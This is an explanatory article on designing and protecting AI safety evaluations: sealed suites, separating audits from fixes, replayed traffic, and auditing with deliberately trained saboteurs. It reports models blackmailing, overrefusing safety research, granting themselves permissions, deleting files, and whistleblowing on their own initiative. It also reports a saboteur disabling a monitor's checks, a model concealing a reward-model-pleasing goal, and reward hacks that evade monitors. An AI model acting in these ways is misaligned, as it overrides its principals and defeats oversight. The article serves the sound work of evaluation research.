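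| Response to the first model's failure | Bound on the replacement's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Learn only that it failed, and keep the suite | 0.18% |
| Read one failing transcript and remove that scenario | 0.53% |
| Read 20 failing transcripts and remove those scenarios | 5.5% |
| Read everything and draw 2,000 new scenarios | 0.18% |

A developer who reads one transcript can build the replacement around any of 2,000 scenarios. Each choice leads to one replacement that doesn't depend on the other 1,999 scenarios, so the formula applies with about 2,000 candidates. With 20 transcripts, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ choices. The developer has to decide in advance how many transcripts to read.

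These bounds assume that the scenarios are independent. Gal advises organisers to keep closely related questions in the same set, for example by using some cuisines to train a cooking assistant and others to test it. A safety suite may contain many variants of a few basic situations, as did the blackmail suite that Anthropic used on Claude Haiku 4.5. Reading one transcript from such a suite would reveal all the variants of that situation, so the developer would have to remove them all.

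Running the sealed scenarios one at a time uses up fewer of them. The developer puts them in random order, stops at a model's first failure, reads that transcript, and starts the next model on the first unused scenario. A model that fails 2% of the time uses about 50 scenarios on average. If the limit on the failure rate is 0.5% and there are at most 20 candidates, a model must complete about 1,200 scenarios without a failure to pass. That leaves 800 of the 2,000 scenarios for failed attempts, enough for about 16 models that fail 2% of the time. The developer can move the used scenarios to the open suite.

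Sealing doesn't make a test harder to recognise, because a model can pick up on unrealistic features without anyone having seen a transcript.

### How Anthropic separates tests from fixes

Anthropic's published practice resembles the division into open and sealed suites, but its developers get more than one bit. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes three layers. The outer layer consists of broad audits and monitoring of training and deployment. Anthropic doesn't train against these or use them to compare possible fixes. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both of the others.

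Staff can use the small test as an open suite, and reusing it until it is no longer informative doesn't directly damage the audits. But someone has to read the original failure to build the test, and what they learn can still influence the next model, so the one-bit bound doesn't apply to the outer layer. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits influence training indirectly, and that repeatedly adjusting training in response to test results could do as much harm as training on the tests themselves.

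For subtle problems, the company tries to limit this by looking for a cause before choosing a fix. In one case, its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff showed that certain stylistic features of prompts caused this, and traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing training datasets. They corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests, so a fall in refusals on those requests was evidence that they had fixed the cause.

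Another fix followed early internal use of Mythos Preview, when the model sometimes gave itself extra permissions or deleted things while working around an obstacle. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this, but didn't copy the situations in which the behaviour had appeared or test the new environments against any evaluation during development. If later versions behave better in similar real work, the improvement has to come from generalisation. This gives a fairer estimate of g, defined earlier as the share of deployment failures that the fix removes.

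This approach can be slow and may leave known problems in place. The fix for blackmail took several months. Anthropic says it has deliberately left some behaviours alone because it hasn't studied their causes well enough to fix them properly. These behaviours include whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

Keeping tests away from training also requires reliable data handling. Anthropic uses canary strings to filter public test sets out of its training data. These are distinctive character sequences that test authors include so that developers can find and remove copies. Anthropic also says it didn't build close copies of its alignment tests to train Mythos Preview. It aimed for a similar separation in its tests of Fable 5.1, many of which cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target.

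The separation has sometimes failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review by Claude that Anthropic published in its August 2026 risk report. Claude reported that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Readers can't tell which results to discount unless they know which evaluations leaked. A sealed suite therefore needs regular checks for leaks.

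### Fresh tests

New scenarios solve the problem of leaked items, at least until the new ones leak too. They also restore a suite after the developer has read its transcripts. But if the developer has seen only pass-or-fail results and stops at the first pass, the old suite gives the same guarantee as a new one, which is why the first and last rows of the table have the same bound.

Even if every model is tested on a fresh suite, each bad one could still pass by luck. With a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs about 7,600 scenarios to test up to 100 candidates on one sealed suite. Giving each of the 100 candidates a fresh suite could take 760,000 scenarios for the same overall guarantee.

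Fresh tests from the same source as the old ones don't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, as the example of the visible passwords showed. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Petri, its automated auditing tool. The release added 70 scenarios, which help with leakage and coverage. It also included separate changes to make the simulations more realistic, which are meant to reduce recognition.

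Renewal also can't fill gaps that the test writers don't know about. Anthropic lists several weak areas in its Fable 5.1 audit, including very long tasks and groups of models working together. Most of the audit is in English, so it underweights misbehaviour that is more common in other languages. Writing another 2,000 scenarios with the same mix would not fill these gaps.

### Replayed conversations

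Replaying production traffic avoids some of these difficulties, because the replays look much like real use and the developer can draw new conversations for every model. The developer can then read every failure without using up the test. A narrow fix is also less of a worry, because a fix that works in conversations like those in the sample should work in most real ones, as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

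But usage changes, and Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new tools, changes in privacy rules and seasonal patterns as causes. In their data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. They suggest that sampling only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. Even recent conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had, and a feasible sample will still miss very rare failures.

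Outside testers usually can't get recent conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. WildChat is useful for comparing models from different companies, but developers can train on it, as they can on any public test set.

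OpenAI fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts and its graders' instructions before looking at the real failure rates, so nobody could adjust either to fit the results. Real conversations with a new model are a particularly good holdout because they don't exist while the developer is training it. However, the results arrive only after release, so they can't inform the decision to release that model. They can show how far to trust the next forecast, as long as the researchers fix that one in advance too.

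### Testing the test with flawed models

All the methods so far protect a suite or replace it, but they don't show whether the suite was sensitive enough. To find out, a developer can train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the suite detects the misbehavior.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit this way. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of the company. To make the training data, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, then deleted the instruction and kept the replies. In one audit scenario, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for dangerous behaviour, and it stopped the crashes by switching off the checks.

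Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, received results for the three saboteurs and two harmless models without knowing which was which. The automated auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman identified all five correctly within two hours.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but there were too few of them to change the averages much. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 for misbehaviour instead of 1, the average would rise by only 0.04. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. To find rare failures, developers should look at the worst results as well as the average. Adding noise to the average would make such failures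 even harder to detect.

The harmless models in this experiment also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

Three saboteurs are too few to estimate how often the audit works. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them, Anthropic would need to test 59 saboteurs without missing one. The result also applies only to models that don't hide what they are doing. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train any saboteur to behave well when it recognised a test, but they name doing so as a next step.

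*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it expected to score highly with reward models, the AI systems that rate replies during training, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, but they could use methods such as studying the training data, so their success doesn't show that a suite of scenarios would have been enough. Anthropic later built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. Automated searches for bad behaviour failed to uncover its hidden aim, so other developers could usefully try their own suites on this model.

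Developers can check their graders the same way, using transcripts that contain known failures. Anthropic tested the monitors it uses during training on a varied set of reward hacks, and the monitors detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. The hacks they missed included doing only the part of a task that counts towards the score. Running many more tests would do little to reveal the kinds of failure that a grader misses.

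Reusing a collection of flawed models can also make it a less reliable test. If developers keep adjusting an audit until it catches the same five models, they are reusing a test set of five. To find out whether the audit has improved, they need new flawed models, preferably from people who didn't help design the audit.
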